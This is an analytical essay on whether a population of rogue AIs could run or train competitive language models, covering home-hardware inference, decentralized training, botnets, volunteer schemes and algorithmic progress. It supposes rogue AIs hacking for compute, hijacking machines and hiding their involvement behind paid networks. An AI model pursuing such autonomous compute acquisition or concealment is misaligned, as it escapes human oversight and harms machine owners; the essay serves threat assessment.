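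For rogue AIs, the cyber gap probably matters more than the average gap, since many of them would depend on hacking to get computers. It gives them a reason to want a better model than they can download, but the one they can download is already useful for hacking. In another Epoch AI study, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Pretraining a whole new model on trillions of tokens of general text would be an expensive way for an agent to get better at hacking.

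### What home computers can run

All of this assumes that the population can run K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model page lists 96 weight files, most of them about 17 gigabytes, for a total of roughly 1.6 terabytes. Moonshot has already compressed the model to this size by storing most of the parameters as four-bit numbers, with small groups of them sharing a scale factor. The download would take about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

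A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so three servers can hold K3. Renting them at a dollar per GPU-hour would cost about $17,500 a month. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them, but that advice is for serving many users efficiently. A population of rogue AIs with a modest income and somewhere to rent servers could run K3 on fewer.

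Just holding the weights on home computers would take about 50 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. If the cards were in 50 different homes, every token would have to pass from one to the next, and at 30 milliseconds per hop the model would produce one token every 1.5 seconds. The chain could work on many texts at once, so its total output might be respectable, but if one owner switched off a computer, the chain would stop working until the population found a replacement.

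A single home computer could instead keep K3 on its solid-state drive and read in only the parameters used for each token, which come to about 52 gigabytes. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second would take around ten seconds per token, or perhaps half that if the computer kept the most frequently used parameters in memory. An email of 500 tokens would take about an hour. That might be fast enough for an agent with no deadlines, but it would be far too slow for hacking, where a single task can require hundreds of thousands of tokens.

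So rogue AIs running on home computers have a different target, the best model they can download and run there. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models of any kind within a year. Epoch has not updated that finding, but its newer index scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At four bits per parameter, a model that size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card.

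Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9, above OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 and a little below its o3, which came out ten months before the Qwen model. The old finding therefore seems to have remained true at least until early 2026. The check is crude, because the hosted model may perform better than a compressed copy run at home, and the error range on its score is 141 to 151.

By the same scores, the best open-weight model of any size had already passed 144.9 in July 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3-235B. Agents limited to gaming cards were therefore about seven months behind agents that could run any open-weight model. Since then, the largest open models have almost tripled in size, but the memory on gaming cards hasn't. Whether the gap has grown depends on how much of K3's improvement developers have managed to get into small models, which nobody seems to have measured.

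### Would a self-trained model fit any better?

A population without enough memory to run K3 could not train an equally large model instead, because training takes far more memory than running. At 16 bits per parameter, the usual precision for training, one copy of K3's weights takes up 5.6 terabytes. The training system must also store the corrections for each parameter, a running record of earlier corrections and the intermediate results of every layer. These bring the total to tens of terabytes, according to 华尔街见闻.

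A population of rogue AIs could try to fit the same ability into less memory by training a model with fewer experts. Before building K2, the Kimi Team measured how much extra training compute this takes, in small-scale experiments that kept eight experts active and varied the total. A model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much training compute as one with 384 to predict text equally well. If that held at full size, a population could train a model about as good as K2 with roughly 180 billion parameters instead of a trillion, using about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model would still need three or four gaming cards to run.

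A smaller model is a much easier target. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that runs on one gaming card. The Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters would have taken about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) gives that token count for an earlier model built on Qwen. Either compute figure is about a thirtieth of the estimate for K3 and would cost around $400,000 at H100 prices, well below the level at which Ngo expected a rogue operation to attract attention.

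Break-even looks closest for small models. A population spread over thousands of home computers can't easily run one enormous model on them, but it could in principle pool their computing power to train a small model and then give every computer its own copy. This is harder than the low compute estimates suggest, because developers often distil their small models from large ones, and the estimates don't include the compute that went into the large ones. A population could do the same by renting a few servers to run K3 as the teacher, but it would be competing with developers who have the same teacher, better data and experience from several earlier attempts.

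Rogue AIs' best chance of beating the models they can download may be to train one for hardware that developers ignore. Alibaba and OpenAI choose model sizes that suit data centres, laptops and popular graphics cards. AIs running mostly on television boxes with an awkward amount of memory might find that one download is slightly too big and the next is much smaller than necessary. A model built for exactly that memory could be better than both, but compressing the larger download a bit more would often make it fit with almost no effort.

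## How much training stolen or volunteered computers could support

The 950 H100s that could match Kimi K2's training compute in three months would normally sit in one building, connected by very fast cables. A rogue population without access to such a building might turn to decentralized training, which means training one model on many separate machines connected only by ordinary internet. Volunteers might lend the machines, or the population might take them over. Thousands of gaming cards have a high combined speed in theory, but much of it is wasted unless the machines can work for long stretches without exchanging much data.

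### Why home connections are a problem

The usual way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and computes corrections to the parameters from its own share of the text. The machines then average their corrections, apply the average, and start the next step with identical copies. Each machine therefore has to send and receive a number for every parameter at every step.

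A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so one exchange of 32-bit numbers would take about eight days at that speed. Training the model took roughly 235,000 steps. With one exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Machines in a conventional run also have to wait for each other. If one drops out, the rest stop until the operator replaces it or restarts the run. Even in a data centre, Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora*. Home computers would stop such a run far more often, because their owners switch them off and restart them.

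In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI was more hopeful about the connections, because some methods greatly reduce the data sent between computers, but doubted that anyone could gather enough machines.

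### Sending less data

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Each machine, or each group of machines with fast links between them, starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps. It then works out how far each weight has moved and sends that difference to the others. The network updates the shared model as follows:

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each copy's weights)

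If α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the copies' weights. DiLoCo usually also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next. Every machine then loads the new weights and goes back to training alone. With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic falls by a factor of 500, which cuts the 5,000 years of transfers to ten. The developers found that this reduced the model's quality only slightly.

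The machines can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a method that divides the weights into blocks of 4,096. For each block, a machine sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every change as a 32-bit number. The machine stores what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small changes in the same direction build up until they are large enough to send.

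Together, the two methods would in theory shorten ten years of transfers to 25 days, but nobody seems to have shown that such heavy compression works with 500 steps between exchanges. Covenant's machines exchanged updates every 30 steps. They also downloaded every update that the network selected, which is manageable with 20 participants but not with a million. In a larger network, each machine would need to exchange data with only some of the others. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method closer to this, in which machines swap fewer parameters with more peers. This limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

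DiLoCo and compression don't help a machine that is too small to hold the model, so developers split the model's layers across several machines. Each machine runs its layers and passes the result to the machine with the next ones. The corrections later travel back along the same route. This lets a gaming card help train a model many times larger than it could hold alone.

Machines in the assembly line also have to send each other a lot of data. In the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, each handover involves 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits per number, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a connection of 200 megabits per second. The team designed the layers so that their results are always combinations of a small, shared set of directions. A machine therefore needs to send only about 50 coordinates per token, from which the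 next machine can reconstruct the full result exactly.

This kind of splitting becomes more practical as models get bigger. If a developer doubles the width of the layers, each machine sends twice as much data but does four times as much arithmetic, so it spends a smaller share of its time on communication. Adding more handovers between machines increases that share.

Better methods also exist for coping with failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google system in which groups of chips keep training when another group breaks down. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88% of the time on useful training, compared with 27% for conventional data parallelism. Google also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Gemma 4 models trained with the system averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with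 64.4% for conventionally trained ones. But the links between the four regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 30 times as fast as a typical home upload.

### The cost of adding more copies

Copies that train alone drift apart, and averaging them gives a worse model than training one copy on all the text. The gap grows with the number of copies. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight DiLoCo copies. For each model size, the total amount of text was the same regardless of the number of copies. With eight copies, prediction error was 3.9% higher than with conventional training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

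Small differences in prediction error can take a lot of compute to make up. Epoch AI calculated from these results that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for *n* nodes is

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

which comes to about 6 at 10,000 nodes. A network of that size would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

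The experiments don't determine this number very precisely. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their results, in which the error is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116 for N parameters and M copies. If a developer compensates for extra copies by training a larger model on proportionally more text, the formula implies a penalty of 1.6 at eight copies and nearly 9 at 10,000.

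The penalty shrank as models grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, but seems to have stopped shrinking after that. With four copies, it was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion. The team didn't try eight copies on the two largest models.

### What people have trained over the internet

As of late 2025, the largest decentralized pretraining runs were INTELLECT-1 by Prime Intellect, the Protocol Model 8B by Pluralis and Consilience 40B by Nous Research. Epoch AI estimated that they each used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest closed models at the time. The table compares two of them with three runs from 2026. Its compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, whose compute was measured.

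| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 20 servers with 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 60 outside machines and 44 of the company's own |
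| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s |

Covenant-72B seems to be the largest finished run. It used about a sixth of Kimi K2's compute and a fortieth of the central guess for Kimi K3's. The connections hardly slowed it down. The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time training.

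Covenant-72B was respectable for its size but well behind current models. It answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant-72B is also weak evidence about home computers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections, but each of them had to supply at least eight B200s. A server with eight B200s rents for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to cryptocurrency developers, also reported plans for a trillion-parameter run in May 2026, but a plan made a month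 in advance doesn't tell us much about what is feasible.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training it after two days to save money. It processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. The run showed that 16 single GPUs in different places can pass work along an assembly line at about 65% of data-centre speed.

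Pluralis-8B is the closest thing to a test on home hardware. Avraham and colleagues opened the run to anyone with a suitable machine and barred nearly all data-centre GPUs. The run lasted 40 days and reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. Over that time, 330 outside machines took part at some point. They left 607 times in total, but the model's error stayed close to that of a conventional reference run.

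Many of the outside machines were probably servers with gaming cards in them rather than home computers. The team required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection. The median outside machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which hardly any home computer has.

### How large a network could get

Even if Epoch AI is right to be optimistic about the connections, someone would still have to gather enough machines. One of Epoch AI's comparisons is with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, the project reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the central guess for K3. By Lidin and colleagues' figures, Covenant-72B's machines averaged about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so Folding@home at its peak was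 about 35 times as fast.

The 2 × 10^25 figure is an upper bound for several reasons. Folding@home's peak was brief, and *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) gives a lower peak of 1.2 × 10^18 for March 2020. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so the speeds don't carry over directly. Protein simulations split easily into jobs that each computer can finish without waiting for the others.

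Epoch AI's total also leaves out its own penalty for adding nodes. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. If each acted as a separate node, the penalty would divide their useful computation by about 11.5, and 100 days of training would be equivalent to only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre, less than K2 took. With 280,000 of today's faster gaming cards, each sustaining 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, the same calculation gives 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat above K2's total and far below K3's.

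The higher ceiling comes from a comparison with Bitcoin. Epoch AI estimated that the Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment, and that the same money would pay for a data-centre site able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's chips can't train language models, so the comparison only indicates how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them for it. To attract that much hardware, a rogue population would have to offer similar payments rather than rely on free use of spare home computers.

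Epoch AI also found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run should have reached nearly 10^25 FLOP by late 2026. If Covenant-72B is still the largest, growth over the past year has been far slower.

### How many machines it would take to match K2 and K3

Suppose a population gets 20% of a good gaming card's 10^14 FLOP per second from each machine, day and night, for 30 days:

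10^14 × 0.2 × (2.592 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The 20% figure is realistic for a machine that stays on. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every 10^12 FLOP its machines were rated to do. Each token needed about 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP, so the machines ran at about 22% of their rated speed.

Without any penalty, the population would need 58,000 machines for 30 days to match K2. Adding machines makes each one less useful, so with the penalty the number *n* has to satisfy

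n × (5.2 × 10^19) / n^0.195 = 3.0 × 10^24

The solution is about 820,000 machines, at a penalty of 14. The table shows the same calculation for K3 and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model.

| Model to match | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Machines without penalty | Machines with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | 30 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | 90 | 3,500 | 26,000 |
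| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30 | 58,000 | 820,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 90 | 19,000 | 210,000 |
| Kimi K3 | about 2 × 10^25 | 30 | 390,000 | 8.7 million |
| Kimi K3 | about 2 × 10^25 | 90 | 130,000 | 2.2 million |

Tripling the length of the run cuts the number of machines needed almost fourfold, because a smaller network also has a smaller penalty. For the same reason, the uncertainty in K3's compute has a large effect on the number of machines. Over the plausible range for K3, a 90-day run would need from 0.9 million to 3.8 million.

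The penalty is the weakest part of the calculation. Charles and colleagues tested up to eight copies, and Covenant-72B used about 20. A formula that fits eight copies may be badly wrong at 820,000, and nobody knows whether averaging that many would work at all. With the steeper penalty from Charles and colleagues' combined formula, matching K2 in 30 days would take 1.7 million machines.

These machines also have too little memory to hold a copy of K2. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for K2 comes to 17 terabytes, or the memory of about 700 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Even one of K2's 61 layers would be too big to train on a single card. The population would have to split each layer across several cards, and the pieces of a layer exchange data more often than whole layers do.

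Such groups should reduce the penalty, which comes from averaging separate copies of the model, because 700 machines that share one copy should count as one node. If the groups worked as efficiently as Pluralis-8B did, the population could match K2 in 30 days with about 170,000 machines. But Pluralis-8B passed its work through only seven stages and Orion-100B through 16. A group of 700 home computers would probably be much less efficient, which could easily cancel out the benefit of grouping them.

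The estimate of 820,000 machines assumes that they stay on all day. If each one trained for only eight hours a day, the run would need 3.2 million. All of these figures also assume that the run works the first time and that the training data is already available.

Small models remain the most plausible target. Each copy of gpt-oss-20b would need around 14 gaming cards during training, and the full run would take 26,000 machines 90 days, which is far fewer machines than Folding@home had. But OpenAI released that model in August 2025, and better small models have come out since. Rogue AIs that matched it would have spent three months training a model no better than one they could have downloaded in well under an hour on a fast connection.

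### Volunteers and stolen machines

Volunteered computers are easier to use than stolen ones because their owners can choose suitable hardware, install the software and leave the machines running. The problem is finding enough volunteers. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join its run, but they came from only 612 internet addresses, because most applicants' software sent repeated requests. That was plenty for Pluralis, which limited the run to about 60 outside machines at a time, but it would have needed more than a thousand times as many applicants for the 30-day K2 run.

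In 2024, Long argued that decentralized networks would grow much larger if they rewarded people for taking part, as Bitcoin does. At least 70 different participants contributed to the Covenant-72B training run, and they received cryptocurrency in return. A rogue population could copy this arrangement and might not need to reveal that AIs were behind it. But it would then in effect be renting GPUs, and renting them in a data centre would usually work better.

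A single rich donor could also provide more computing than a crowd of small contributors. In September 2026 the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation gave computing time to Marin, an open research project, to train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That training run requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and not far short of K2. But the foundation gave to a public research project with named leaders, and it is hard to imagine a known rogue population getting such a gift.

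Stolen machines are available in larger numbers. Criminals have built botnets of millions of hacked devices under one controller. But as with Hobson's 90% of the internet, many of those devices would add very little to a training run. Folding@home shows how much a graphics card (GPU) matters. Its GPUs supplied about 94% of its speed and its 4.8 million CPUs the rest, so an average GPU did as much as 270 CPUs.

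There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many hacked computers have good graphics cards. Kryś and colleagues called for future work to estimate precisely how much compute consumer GPUs could supply. Matching K2 in 30 days would take a botnet of 8.2 million machines if one in ten had a suitable card, or 82 million if one in a hundred did.

The owners of stolen machines also haven't agreed to take part, and some would investigate because a graphics card under full load is hot and noisy and uses a lot of electricity. A security update could remove thousands of stolen machines on the same day, while volunteers mostly leave one at a time. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse once fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in each round of averaging, but recovered after the system dropped the missing machines. A run could therefore survive sudden losses,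 though replacements would have to download the current weights before they could help.

Open networks also have to guard against people who want to spoil the model. Covenant's network tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and rejected updates that looked bad or copied. A rogue network would attract more determined opponents, who might send harmful updates by joining as volunteers or regaining control of stolen machines.

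Existing networks also depend on central services that someone could shut down. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of its model on its own machines and controlled who could join. But after Covenant's team left the network in April 2026, other participants restarted it from the public code, according to BlockEden.xyz.

### Training a model or running more copies

The same machines could run a downloaded model instead. A copy of K2 at four bits per parameter needs about 520 gigabytes of memory, which around 25 gaming cards can hold with some room to spare. The 820,000 machines in the example could hold about 33,000 copies. If the population used the machines for training, it would give up those copies for a month and end up with a model about as good as the one it already had.

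Running a model across home computers is slow but works today. On BigScience's *Petals* network, volunteers' computers each hold part of a model and pass the work between them. The network produces up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but a long hacking task could take a day or more.

Running copies is also much easier than training a model. The copies can work independently, so adding more doesn't make them less efficient. If an owner switches off a computer, the population loses at most one copy until it finds a replacement. The copies are useful from the first day, whereas a model halfway through training is usually worse than the free download.

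A simple condition shows when training could still be worthwhile. Suppose the population uses a fraction *f* of its machines to train for *T* months, and the new model stays ahead of the best download for *L* months. Let a copy of the new model do *v* times as much useful work as a copy of the download on the same hardware. Training then pays if

(v − 1) × L > f × T

The right side is the work the population gives up while it trains, and the left side is the extra work it gets while its model is ahead. If the population trains on every machine for three months and then leads for three months, each copy has to be twice as useful as before to make up for the lost work. If the new model only matches the best download, *v* is 1 and the population gains nothing.

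A very large population can meet this condition more easily. If the training run needs only 5% of its machines, the new model has to be 5% more useful, because every machine can switch to it afterwards. The population gives up even less if it has run out of useful work for some of its copies, as may happen when nobody is left to hire them. Their machines could then be used for training with little loss to the rest of the population.

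The condition also assumes that several weak copies can replace one strong copy, which isn't always true. If the downloaded model can't do a task however many times it tries, a population might give up many of its copies to get a model that can. It would still have to train a model better than the best download, and training anything near K3's level would take millions of machines or a much more efficient method.

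## Whether better algorithms would favour a rogue population

Every year, developers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer FLOP. A run that needs 820,000 home computers today might need far fewer in a few years. Epoch AI expected these gains and more efficient hardware to keep decentralized runs from falling too far behind the leading models.

Better algorithms would clearly help a population with a fixed target, such as one that only wanted a model as good as Kimi K2. But the makers of the next open-weight model can use published improvements too. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, the effective compute of both triples and the ratio between them stays the same. The population can gain on the makers only if it has an advantage that the makers lack.

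### How far behind a small trainer would be

Suppose the effective compute of the best open-weight model grows by a factor of *g* each year. The best model of *t* years ago then had 1/*g*^*t* as much as today's. A population with *S* times too little compute, using the same methods as everyone else, can match the model for which *g*^*t* = *S*. Taking logarithms gives

years behind = ln(S) / ln(g)

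This is the age of the open-weight model that the population could match today. If *S* never changes, the population stays that many years behind.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough value for *g*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a figure based on Epoch AI's data that implies a gain of about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, DeepSeek's 13-point gain in the year to December 2025 corresponds to a 7.4-fold increase in effective compute. Better methods, better data and further training supplied a factor of 5.8 of that increase.

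For a population with a hundredth of the compute it needs,

years behind = ln(100) / ln(7.4) ≈ 2.3

The population would also be about 30 index points behind, nearly four times the average gap between open and closed models. If *g* doubled, the lag would fall to 1.7 years, but it would still be 30 points behind. Epoch AI could therefore be right that decentralized runs won't trail by many years, even if their models are no closer in ability.

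The formula gives only rough estimates, as two real models show. Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of the compute of Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model when Covenant's training run finished in early 2026. The formula puts Covenant 15 months behind, but it did about as well on a test of academic knowledge as a model from 2023. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash used roughly a ninth of K2.5's compute, if the earlier estimate of its training data is right. The formula puts it 13 months behind, but its index score put it only seven months behind. Alibaba had more experience than Covenant's volunteers, and probably better data and larger models to distil from.

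### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual starting point, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year from 2012 to 2023, or 22,000 over the whole period. Anson Ho and colleagues fitted formulas to hundreds of models and credited better algorithms with the improvement that growth in compute and data couldn't explain.

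Newer estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5 times a year and another of 10 times for all the methods that go into a model, including those used after pretraining. They warn that the training compute of models since 2024 is uncertain, which makes recent efficiency gains hard to measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. He guesses that the companies work out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model, then divide that by the compute they actually used.

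The table shows how different rates would affect a population with a 100-fold shortfall. The last column covers the case where makers of open-weight models also triple their training compute each year, roughly as they did between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years behind if makers' compute stays flat | Years behind if makers' compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 3.1 |
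| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The middle column also shows how many years ahead of everyone else a rogue population would have to be to make up the shortfall with private discoveries alone. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would need a lead of more than four years.

Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 in a year, which is close to the older estimates. It credits changes to the model's architecture, including a design that uses only 16 of 896 experts at a time, and better training and data recipes. Its launch post doesn't explain how the company measured the gain.

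A population that knew only K2's methods would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match K3, instead of 2 × 10^25. It could learn K3's architecture from the published weights and technical report, but the weights don't reveal how Moonshot prepared its data. Its algorithmic advantage *a* would then be between 0.4 and 1, so it would probably start at a disadvantage.

Better data may have contributed more to training efficiency than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per model, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models on fairly easy benchmarks, and the results were noisy. A rogue population could download the same public datasets, and AI agents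 can clean and rewrite text in bulk, but the companies' best datasets are mostly private.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for data and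 methods they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They then compared transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTMs that came before them, using models with at most 29 million parameters. At around 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as an equally good transformer. At a stricter standard of performance, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget in 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that all the innovations together reduced it by a factor of 3,360.

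On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage grows roughly with the 0.39 power of its training compute, so a trainer with a hundredth of the compute gets about a sixth of the advantage. If a rogue population secretly discovered a method of this kind worth a factor of 12 at K3's scale, it would be worth only about a factor of 2 in a run with a hundredth of K3's compute.

The same effect makes the lag longer, because the formula has to use the efficiency gain available at the population's own scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimates of this gain as 1.5 times a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5 times for the largest. If makers doubled their compute every year, a population with a 100-fold shortfall would be 2.9 years behind at the higher rate and 4.2 years at the lower one.

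This evidence has large gaps. The curves extend from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, and changing the difference between their slopes by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Ho and colleagues allowed for gains of this kind in some of their formulas and found that these gains contributed very little. Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This is about 2.5-fold a year, well above the low estimate for small runs.

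A hundredth of K3's compute, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, also isn't small by the standards of these experiments. A rogue population with that much compute could use most of the gains that made transformers so successful. Nobody knows how much the next such method would depend on scale.

Davidson thinks scale dependence makes little difference to an AI company's estimate of its own progress, because the company probably compares models trained only months apart. In his made-up example, training compute triples in a year and the measured gain is about 3, when it would have been 2.5 at constant compute. A rogue population's training run might be 100 times smaller than the makers', so its correction could be much larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise says that if progress depends on scale, new methods can add more ability to a model with a large compute budget than to one with a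 small budget.

### Gains that the labs keep private

AI companies can make large advances without publishing their methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models predict text, and acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve and noted that labs rarely share such data.

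OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Nine months of improvement at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one.

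It isn't clear how much of this came from better algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used newly available compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read the graph as showing almost no pretraining progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge leap. He also reported concerns that a change in how the models split text into tokens, or the small amount of test data, had distorted the curve.

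General capability indices don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A private breakthrough in pretraining might therefore give its owner a smaller lead in practice than in perplexity.

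A rogue population that stole a lab's methods would have an advantage over the makers of open-weight models, but probably not enough to train a better model than the best one it could download. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 index points, equivalent to a factor of about 3.4 in effective compute. Some of that lead must come from the labs' larger training runs. Even if all of it came from secret methods, stealing them would only reduce a 100-fold compute shortfall to about 30-fold. The labs' unreleased models may have a larger lead, which would make their methods more useful to steal.

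### What research needs besides labour

A rogue population might instead make its own discoveries, using the abundant labour Greenblatt had in mind. The 33,000 copies of K2 in the earlier example would probably outnumber the researchers at any AI company.

But the copies would also need a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

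Suppose a population has a total of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of K3's training compute. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did, it would have 2 × 10^22 left for its final run, and its discoveries would have to make training 1,000 times as efficient to match K3. If it used only half its compute on experiments, they would have to make training 200 times as efficient. A population that copied published methods could save most of the compute used for experiments, but it would then have no methods that other developers lack.

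How much extra labour could make up for a lack of experiments is the main point in dispute. If the two contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research output might be proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute)

A population with a hundredth of a company's experimental compute would then need 100 times as much labour to keep up. If every idea needs a large experiment before anyone can tell whether it works, even that much labour wouldn't be enough. Cunningham and colleagues report that two researchers tried to measure how well labour can substitute for compute, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

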